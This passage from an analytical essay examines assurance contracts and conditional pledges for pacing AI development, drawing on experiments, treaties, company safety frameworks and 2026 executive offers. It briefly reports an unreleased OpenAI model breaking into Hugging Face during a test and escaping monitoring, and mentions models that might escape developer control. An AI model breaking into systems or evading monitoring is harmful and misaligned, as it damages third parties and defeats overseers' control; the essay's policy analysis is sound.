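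In the other groups only the first three contributions were useful, so the best arrangement was for three players to contribute and three to free ride. Agreements formed in only 47.5% of rounds. A three-member rule was in place 59 times and failed 31 times, mostly because someone whose signature was essential refused to sign. In 18 of those cases, the person who blocked the agreement had voted for the rule.

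Blocking an agreement looks odd because it lowered the player's own payoff. In the version where all players had the same payoffs, each player got 10 if no agreement formed. If three joined, each member got 13.5 and each free rider got 23.5. A player who blocked the agreement therefore gave up 3.5 to stop three free riders from gaining 13.5 each. McEvoy and colleagues explain this as a dislike of inequality. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) also found that players often deliberately blocked profitable agreements when the rules allowed free riders, while rules that required everyone to join worked very well.

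Three developers who sign a three-firm contract face a similar choice. Each gets 0.5, while the two outsiders get 3 each. Company directors may care less about fairness than students do, but they have a commercial reason to object to the gap, since outsiders could use their extra profits to win more customers. Blocking may therefore be at least as common among rivals as in the laboratory, and a three-firm contract could fail even though all three signatories would gain from it.

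The main danger of requiring everyone to join is that a party that would not benefit from the agreement can block it by refusing. These experiments did not test that danger, because every player stood to gain from a full agreement. Governments have run into the problem repeatedly.

### Negotiating one number for everybody

Groups can also bargain over how much each member will do. Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared three ways of bargaining. Players negotiated individual commitments (as in the Paris climate agreement), a complex package (as in the Kyoto Protocol), or a single minimum that applied to everyone. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, a follow-up, reports that in the original experiment four players with unequal stakes negotiated a binding contract over a computer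 network, with no mention of climate change. The single minimum led to substantially more cooperation than either alternative.

The example shows why it might. Suppose a developer loses 2.5 by restraining itself for a full year, and its restraint gives each of the five firms, including itself, a benefit of 1. If a selfish firm offers an extra tenth of a year for itself alone, it loses 0.25 and gains 0.1, so it offers as little as possible. If it proposes an extra tenth of a year for all five firms, it still loses 0.25 but gains 0.5, so under a common commitment it has reason to propose the full year.

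Developers with unequal leads would disagree about the right number. The players in the experiment also had unequal stakes, and the common minimum still worked better. But their contract was binding once they agreed on it, so the experiment did not test how to keep an agreement after reaching it.

### Races, and AI agents as players

None of these games is a race, in which a player who holds back may fall too far behind to recover. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how 172 pairs of people behaved in one. Raising the maximum risk of losing everything from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often they played unsafe, and their general attitude to risk made no significant difference either. But in the fullest statistical models, an unsafe move by the rival nearly doubled the odds that a player would play unsafe on the next move. Players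 who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

The experiment had no pledges, but its results suggest that people will reciprocate restraint, as a conditional pledge requires, and that the firm in last place is most likely to refuse. These patterns came from exploratory analysis after the planned tests had found nothing, so they need to be replicated.

Researchers have recently begun to run such games with AI agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off, with instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale from 0% (everybody defects) to 100% (everybody cooperates), the models averaged 7%. The average rose to 70% when they could delegate their decision to a mediator that followed public rules based on how many players had delegated. Such a mediator could,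 for example, cooperate on everyone's behalf if all had delegated and defect otherwise, which is close to an assurance contract. The average was 80% with contracts that let players pay one another for cooperating, and 59% with repeated play alone.

The models wrote the mediators' rules and voted on which to use. An older model, GPT-4o, still scored only 24% with a mediator. In a simulated population where better-scoring models gradually replaced the rest, the score with mediation reached 100%. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism they tested, so the mediator makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

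Refunds matter as well. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) had five models play a threshold game without refunds. Six players each start with 40 units and pay into a pool over ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, everyone may lose their remaining savings. Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Four also paid when the risk was zero and paying could only reduce their savings. Several could work out which choice earned more but hardly changed what they paid. When everyone else paid exactly an equal share, a single player who stopped in the last round often caused the group to miss its target. A contract that activates with only the minimum number of signatories is similarly vulnerable to a single defection.

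The language models in these experiments are not reliable stand-ins for executives. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that only one model in twelve reproduced the usual human decline in contributions to a public good. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran AI races with two to five players and found that adding competitors had no consistent effect. The models behaved very differently from one another, and some that could recite the rules miscalculated the payoffs. These experiments will be more directly relevant if companies let AI agents negotiate for them.

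### Treaties that reached their thresholds

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, could not take effect until it had 11 ratifications from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of those chemicals. That threshold was hard to reach without the United States and the European Community, the two largest consumers, so neither had to fear acting without the other. Both ratified in 1988, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, less than 16 months after its adoption. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

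The threshold only partly explains the Montreal Protocol's success. The treaty also discouraged free riding by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside, and chemical companies were already developing substitutes. In terms of the example, these conditions reduced what a developer would lose by holding back and what it would gain by releasing alone, and the threshold then removed the remaining fear of going first.

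The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 could take effect only after at least 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The number of ratifying countries passed 55 in 2002. The emissions condition was harder to meet because the United States, with about 36%, had rejected the treaty in 2001. Russia had about 17%, and the other industrialised countries together had less than 47%, so Russia alone could block the treaty.

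Russia used this position to win concessions. In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia to enter the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help speed up ratification. Russia ratified that November, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption. Yet Russia's own target required no effort, because it only had to keep emissions from exceeding their 1990 level, and they had fallen far below that when the Soviet economy collapsed.

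A threshold weighted by size can give the most bargaining power to a member that contributes very little. Suppose an organiser wanted to give the largest AI developer a strong voice, so the contract would take effect only if firms with at least 55% of the five developers' combined computing power signed. If the shares were 36%, 17%, 17%, 15% and 15% and the largest firm refused, the other four would have 64% between them. Any one of those four could then block the contract and demand something in return for signing.

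### A treaty that named its members

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in 1996. It cannot take effect until 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors at the time, have ratified it. Well over 170 countries have ratified, but thirty years later the treaty is still not in force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but did not ratify, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

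The drafters named states because a test ban would have achieved little without the countries most able to test, just as a pause might achieve little without the leading AI developer. But naming them gave a veto to governments that did not want the treaty. India objected to the clause during the negotiations, partly because it put pressure on India to join when it had no intention of doing so.

An agreement that requires every party to join can succeed when they all want the result. McEvoy and colleagues note that the convention protecting the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic needed ratification by all 13 parties, and it took effect in 1998. Those countries were neighbours that shared a sea and had similar interests.

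The test ban also shows that restraint can continue when a threshold is not met. The five recognised nuclear powers announced no further test explosions for more than 25 years after the treaty opened, although it bound none of them. They had stopped for their own reasons, including the ability to check their weapons by computer simulation. A strict assurance contract releases everyone if the threshold is not met, so an organiser might want the parties to keep up some lesser measure in the meantime.

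### An offer that nobody took up

In March 2007 the European Union promised to cut its emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020, whatever other countries did. It offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable reductions and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately, but it never moved to the higher target.

The EU had not defined "comparable" or "adequately" precisely enough for another government to tell when it had done enough, and the EU itself would decide whether others had. Other countries made conditional offers around the same time. Australia promised a 5% cut, rising to as much as 25% on various conditions, and New Zealand offered a cut of between 10% and 20% if there was a suitable global agreement. Each government set its own terms, and no one was responsible for working out which offers could be satisfied together.

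The EU's offer might have failed even with a clearer condition. In the example, a firm that offers to hold back if the other four do so adds only 1 to each rival's payoff, which is too little to justify the 2.5 each rival would have to give up. If all five firms make matching offers, each gets 5 for giving up 2.5. The EU offered an extra ten percentage points without enough matching offers from others, and that was too small a reward to change US or Chinese policy.

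### Twenty thousand signatures

The Free State Project is one of the clearest examples of an assurance contract outside crowdfunding. In 2001 Jason Sorens, then a doctoral student at Yale, proposed that 20,000 libertarians move to a single small American state, where they would be numerous enough to influence its politics. Signatories promised to move within five years of the project reaching 20,000 signatures. They chose New Hampshire by vote in 2003 and reached the threshold in February 2016.

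By 2022, a year after the five years had run out, about 6,200 people had moved, fewer than a third of the number promised. Nearly 2,000 of them were already there when the project reached its threshold, so they had not waited for the assurance the contract was meant to provide. Signing was free, and breaking the promise carried no penalty. Some signatories had signed more than ten years earlier, before they had the jobs and families that later kept them from moving.

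A political movement may still count 6,200 newcomers as a success, because each one helps and those who stay at home do little harm to those who move. Broken pledges would do more harm among AI developers. If five developers signed and kept their word at the same rate, only one or two would restrain their work, and those firms would be worse off for doing so. Reaching the threshold is therefore worth little to a signatory unless something, such as a forfeitable deposit, holds the others to their pledges.

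### What carries over to a few large companies

Of the experiments' features, the number of players best matches the situation of AI developers. Groups of four to six are close in size to the number of frontier developers, and people in such groups can see that their own choice matters. The crowdfunding groups were larger, and the Free State Project had thousands of members, none of whom could expect to be decisive. In a small group, however, nobody can make up for a defector.

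The stakes in the experiments were much smaller than those AI companies would face. The Purdue students earned an average of $26.25 and the Heidelberg players €11.55. With so little to lose, a student can cooperate on principle or block an unfair agreement out of annoyance. A board that answers to shareholders may be less likely to do either. The treaties had stakes closer to those of AI companies, and the parties bargained hard with whatever leverage the threshold gave them.

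How finely a good can be divided into contributions also matters. In the Purdue campaigns, any student could fill a gap of 29 dollars with a few small pledges. If one of five developers refuses to hold back, its rivals can't make up for it, because a firm can't withhold another firm's system. In the example, though, each additional developer that holds back makes disaster less likely, so the six-person groups in which every contribution counted are the better guide. The results would apply differently if the danger depended on a single release, or if three firms were enough to remove nearly all of it.

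In most of the experiments, players saw each other's pledges or votes but could not talk, explain themselves or make side deals. Executives and diplomats can do all three, which helps them settle who signs but also lets them hold out for concessions, as Russia did. Students in a laboratory can trust the information on their screens about others' choices, whereas developers would often have to rely on what their rivals say.

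Speed may be the greatest difference between these cases and AI development. Reischmann's players needed about ten identical rounds to settle down, and companies would not get ten practice rounds before a pause. The Kyoto Protocol took seven years to reach its threshold, and the Free State Project took about fifteen, but AI models can change within months. Tewolde and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in a paper from April 2026, and by October Huynh and colleagues were testing a GPT-5.6 model. An assurance contract for AI developers would need a closing date weeks away, because a firm that signs while it is level with its rivals may be ahead or behind by the time the last one signs.

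## Company safety policies and their clauses about rivals

Most leading AI developers have promised in writing to hold back a dangerous model in some circumstances. Each company wrote its own promise and can change it without the others' agreement. Most of these promises are if-then commitments that depend on what the company's own model can do. Some companies have added a second condition, based on what their rivals do, that usually lets them set the promise aside.

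### From threshold to halt

An if-then commitment has four steps. The rules about hacking in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are an example.

1. The company describes a dangerous ability in advance. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
2. The company tests its models to see whether any of them has reached the threshold.
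3. If one has, the company must put safeguards in place, such as monitoring how people use the model and protecting it from theft.
4. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company holds back. At OpenAI's lower threshold, called "High", it keeps the model off the market. At Critical, it has promised to "halt further development" until it has worked out which safeguards would be adequate.

OpenAI reached the fourth step in August 2026. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it reported that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold. One of its unreleased models had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and put its largest planned run on hold. On 1 September, it confirmed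 in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical. Two days later, it announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it was releasing the model with stronger protections.

The promise seems to have had some effect, although the break-in may have contributed as much to the pause as the threshold did. OpenAI accepted delays to its research and a monitoring system that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. But OpenAI itself decides which safeguards are enough, and it released Astra 27 days after first concluding that the model might be Critical. A company can also misjudge its models before any threshold applies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

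### Where the promises came from

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed such policies in 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policies". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with the idea. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI published its own policy in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024.

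Governments then asked other companies to adopt safety policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable and to publish a plan for staying below it. Each also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments included no exception for what rivals might do. However, they were voluntary and each company chose its own risk thresholds, so a company could avoid ever having to stop by setting them high.

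Holden Karnofsky gave the idea its usual name in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. A company that expects no dangerous models for decades should lose little by promising to stop if one appears. This helps explain why so many companies have made such promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve with published policies, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It also makes the promises hard to judge, because a company can keep one for years without giving anything up. Keeping it becomes harder when a model approaches the threshold and rivals are close behind.

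### What companies may do if a rival doesn't hold back

OpenAI added a clause about rivals in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a system that has reached the High or Critical threshold, without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

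Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. A post titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it treats the required level of certainty. The post also noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical models.

A less conspicuous passage in the framework may matter more than the rival clause. OpenAI's internal safety group considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether any model's safeguards are sufficient. A careless release by a rival could therefore make OpenAI's existing safeguards look sufficient, even if OpenAI never used the rival clause or met its conditions. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but did not mention either passage.

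Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has looser rules. It says that some of the company's safeguards will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, the company may consider what other public models can do and how well their developers have protected them. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk. The company doesn't promise to announce when it relies on this reasoning, or to stay safer than the other developers. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also found that the company still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

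Anthropic had reserved a similar right in a footnote to the 2024 version of its policy. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements. If it did, it would acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

### Assurance contracts in reverse

Clauses about rivals work like assurance contracts in reverse. The company commits to restraint from the start, and a single model release by a rival can free it from that commitment.

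Suppose all five developers are keeping their finished systems off the market, and each has reserved the right to release if any rival does. One then releases, perhaps because it thinks its system is safe. The table shows the payoffs as the others release under their clauses one by one.

| Developers still holding back | Each of them gets | Each developer that has released gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | (none) |
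| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 0 | (none) | 0 |

At every stage, a developer that is still holding back gains 1.5 by releasing, so it releases as soon as its clause allows, and all five end up with 0. After the first release, the other four still get 1.5 each, so their clauses let them abandon an arrangement that is worth keeping. If each had promised to hold back as long as at least three others did, the other four would still be bound after the first release.

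The arrangement can also fail if any one of the five companies makes a mistake or changes its mind. If each has a 10% chance of releasing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold back for the whole year is 59%.

One advantage of the clauses is that they discourage a deliberate first release. A developer that expects its four rivals to follow immediately would be giving up a payoff of 2.5 for 0. The threat is believable, but it works only if the rivals can follow quickly. If payoffs build up evenly over a year, the first developer to release earns at an annual rate of 4 until the others join in, so it gains by releasing if they take more than seven and a half months. Any limit on the clauses therefore has to slow an accidental collapse without giving the first developer a long head start.

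If a clause requires proof that the rival's system is dangerous, a rumour or the release of a harmless product won't free every developer from its pledge. Getting that proof need not take months if outsiders can test the rival's model. OpenAI's clause has such a requirement, although OpenAI itself would confirm the danger.

Public notice helps most if it comes before the change. With 30 days' notice, governments and customers would have time to put pressure on the first developer, and the remaining four could agree to carry on. OpenAI has promised only to acknowledge a change, which it could do on the day it releases a model.

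A minimum level of safeguards can limit the damage even if every developer uses its clause. Suppose restraint comes in degrees and the four remaining developers may drop to 40% of full restraint but no lower. Each then gets 0.6 instead of 0. The developer that released first gets 1.6, which is less than the 2.5 it had before, so it still has no reason to go first. With a minimum above 62.5%, the four would get even more, but going first would become profitable. OpenAI has promised to stay safer than the rival, which may provide little protection if the rival has almost no safeguards.

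Whether OpenAI can meet its remaining condition, that lowering its safeguards must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, depends on which game the developers are in. In the table above, each release makes a disaster more likely by the same amount, regardless of how many came before, so the condition, read strictly, would never allow OpenAI to use its clause. In the version of the example where one release creates all the risk, further releases add none, so the condition would always be met.

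Both versions can be right for different dangers. Somebody who wants help making a biological weapon needs only one badly protected model, so a second may add little danger. A model that might escape its developer's control adds danger whatever other companies have released. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects this difference. It lists other companies' models as a reason to accept the remaining risk of misuse, but not the remaining risk from models that can automate AI research or might act against their developer's wishes. In both cases, however, the company may consider its protection against theft adequate if it matches other companies' security.

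### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

These limits assume that the company keeps its policy. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, before any rival had triggered its footnote. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

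Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on every developer, so if one stopped while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that stopped would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that an executive said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

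A developer would reason this way if it expected to be the lone holder in the five-developer example, with a payoff of −1.5. The reasoning is sound within its limits, but Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". However, Anthropic was getting closer to having to give something up to keep its old promise. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged in its notes on the policy (2026) that its latest model was still below a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to establish with confidence.

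According to Semafor, a member of Anthropic's board wrote that the company preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens, and in Schelling's account a commitment works the same way, by removing a choice. If a company keeps the choice, its rivals must guess what it will do.

The new policy includes some promises about competitors. They mainly concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

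If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic gives up less this way than it would in an open-ended pause, because it may lose its lead but does not have to fall behind.

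Anthropic pledges to match or exceed its competitors' overall safety, and to delay until it can, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make the same argument. This is a conditional pledge that requires every relevant rival to take part. Anthropic also promises to make a serious effort to copy any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

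These promises don't cover the most likely situation, in which Anthropic is level with its competitors and one of them is careless. Anthropic would then have no duty to wait. In the five-developer example, four firms that held back would still get 1.5 each, but Anthropic's pledge would not require it to be one of them.

Anthropic's pledge resembles OpenAI's clause in that each company binds itself most firmly when all its rivals are careful. They differ when a company is unsure what its rivals are doing: OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival lacks them, while Anthropic may go ahead until it has strong evidence that every relevant rival has them. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they do, so in practice it will often be free to proceed.

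The new policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse without saying so. If Anthropic thinks the danger from the industry's models is high but goes ahead partly because others would do so anyway, it must publish a report comparing its safeguards with its competitors'. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the report must be approved by both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Google DeepMind's framework does not require a published comparison. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but this is true of any company and gives competitors no assurance.

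### How far the companies have retreated

The Wall Street Journal reported that Anthropic had scaled back its safety commitments because of competitive pressure. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that this account left out a lot but did not seem wrong. He added that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. Anthropic's defenders can answer that it had always described the policy as a living document and announced the change openly. But other developers could have relied on the old promise only if they expected it to last.

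The Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index. The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, which they called "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still ranked first, with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

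The institute campaigns for strong action against AI risks, and several of the reviewers share its concerns. The reviewers worked largely from public documents, and four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. These are reasons to treat the grades with caution, but Anthropic's own policy confirms the finding about its pause commitment. The evidence on OpenAI is more mixed, since the company kept its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold and slowed its training the month after the review appeared.

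A unilateral promise would not have solved the problem Anthropic described, since its rivals could still have released their systems. But Anthropic could have kept the promise until a rival did so, as its old footnote allowed. Even in the version of the example where every firm wants to hold back if the others will, each needs to consider its four rivals about 84% reliable before it holds back. A company's policy gives its rivals little reason for that much confidence if the company can rewrite it before it becomes hard to follow.

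## What leading developers have offered to do if others do the same

During 2026, leaders of AI companies also made offers outside their written policies, in interviews, essays and social media posts. Several of these came close to being conditional pledges, but the conditions kept changing. In January, one leader's pledge depended on every company and country in the world doing the same. In June, another company's depended on a few close rivals, and by December a pause had to be global again.

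### From Davos to the staff petition

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would back a pause if he knew every other company and country would pause too. Hassabis said he thought he would. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wished for more time but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement with geopolitical rivals.

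A pledge like Hassabis's is safe to make, since it would never leave a company holding back alone.

In June the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's unit for studying AI's effects on society, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This condition is easier to meet than Hassabis's because it doesn't require companies far behind the leaders to slow down too. But Anthropic stated an expectation, which is weaker than a promise.

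In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei relied more on the law. He wanted mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and a government power to block unsafe ones, modelled on US aircraft regulation. Such a law would bind every developer at once, so no company would have to make its caution conditional on a rival's.

In the July staff petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing the whole frontier, but they don't promise to hold back. The petition's website lists 1,171 signatories. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that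 they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, and didn't want a pause.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the statement because it helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In game theory, something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This matters in a stag hunt, where doubt about the others is the only obstacle to cooperation. Schulman also hoped the labs would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

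### One Saturday in September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September), Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow down. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. By "pacing" he meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders should confirm that they had, not that training should halt.

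His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access to its work, similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei thought that some of this would need government support, partly because competition law may forbid it.
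3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step can't go on indefinitely. Amodei warned, in a passage quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), that if democracies slowed down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. He later wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. An agreement without China could therefore delay the most dangerous models by about a year at most. At half speed, American companies would stay ahead for one or two years, but they would still reach any given level of capability only 6 to 12 months later than at full speed.

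Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown, which helps explain why he also wants to restrict exports of AI chips to China. The calculation is based on Chinese developers keeping up their pace, but they might slow down without new American models to learn from.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty. A ban on obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still.

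The other companies replied within hours. Amodei's essay came out at 10 a.m. Eastern time, according to Berkowitz. An hour later Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access. At 7 p.m. Hassabis approved of the general direction but said the details needed work.

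Altman's promise on evaluators was the only specific one among these replies. If a company agrees only that frontier development needs pacing, no one can later show that it broke its word.

### A joint pledge at the White House

Seventeen days later, several companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists the signatories as President Trump and leaders of Alphabet (Google's parent company), Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. They also agreed to outside audits and board scrutiny, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

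All six companies signed at once, so none had to go first. But the document makes every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely", and no signatory's obligations depend on what the others do. It also sets no limit on speed. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized its terms as companies pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves.

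The pledge has no legal force either. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reported that legislation might follow. On 30 November, Amodei still described Anthropic's latest steps as voluntary and unilateral, which suggests the companies had not signed anything stronger by then.

### A delay without conditions, then a pause with one

As one of those steps, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones. It wanted other companies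 to do the same, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, but it acted without waiting for them.

Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay that announced the delay. Six days later, on 6 December, he posted that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that both should join a global, verifiable pause that included China. He rated the chances of China joining as "very low" but thought it worth trying, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

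The two statements conflict less than they appear to. Amodei called a pause undesirable partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that reason is much weaker if China stops too. His other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that safe AI is possible, count against any long pause. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he also doubted a joint halt would last.

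Amodei thought a worldwide slowdown more realistic. In his view, the United States and its allies would hold China back through export controls, better security at AI labs and action against distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. He also expected China to slow down somewhat by itself, because its leaders see AI as a political threat. He still favoured limited agreements with China, such as a crisis hotline, according to *不單方暫停AI 阿莫代：除非中國也停* (林, 2026). Only those agreements depend on China's consent. The other measures would slow China whether or not it agreed, so they are not conditional pledges.

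### What the offers leave out

| Offer | What is promised | Whose conduct it depends on | How many must join | What starts it | What ends it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis, January | Support for a pause | Every company and country | All | Everyone agreeing to pause | Not stated | Not stated |
| Anthropic Institute, June | To slow or pause (an expectation) | Developers near the frontier | The others near the frontier | Others verifiably slowing | Others speeding up again (implied) | Someone able to verify it |
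| Staff petition, July | Nothing; it asks for tools to slow down | Governments | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Tools still to be developed |
| Evaluator access, September | Ongoing access for outsiders | Nobody else's | Anthropic alone | Anthropic's announcement | No end date | The evaluators |
| Limits on pace, September | Common standards and limits on speed | Developers in democracies, and their governments | No number given | An agreement | At the latest, the loss of the lead over China | The evaluators |
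| White House pledge, September | Internal controls and audits | Nobody else's | Six companies signed | Signature | Any signatory's choice, since it is voluntary | Internal teams, auditors and boards |
| Training delay, November | At least six weeks' delay | Nobody else's | Anthropic alone | Anthropic's decision | January at the earliest | Anthropic |
| Global pause, December | Support for a pause | All major developers, including China's | All | A verifiable global agreement | Not stated | Not stated |

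The three promises that don't depend on anyone else are the most definite. The conditional ones are vaguer, and none has a usable threshold for taking effect. A threshold of "all" developers is clear, but it gives every developer in the world a veto, much as the test-ban treaty gave one to each of its 44 named states. "Near the frontier" avoids that problem but leaves room for argument over who counts. If a Chinese developer six months behind keeps going, a company can count it as a frontier rival or not, depending on whether the company wants to carry on or pause.

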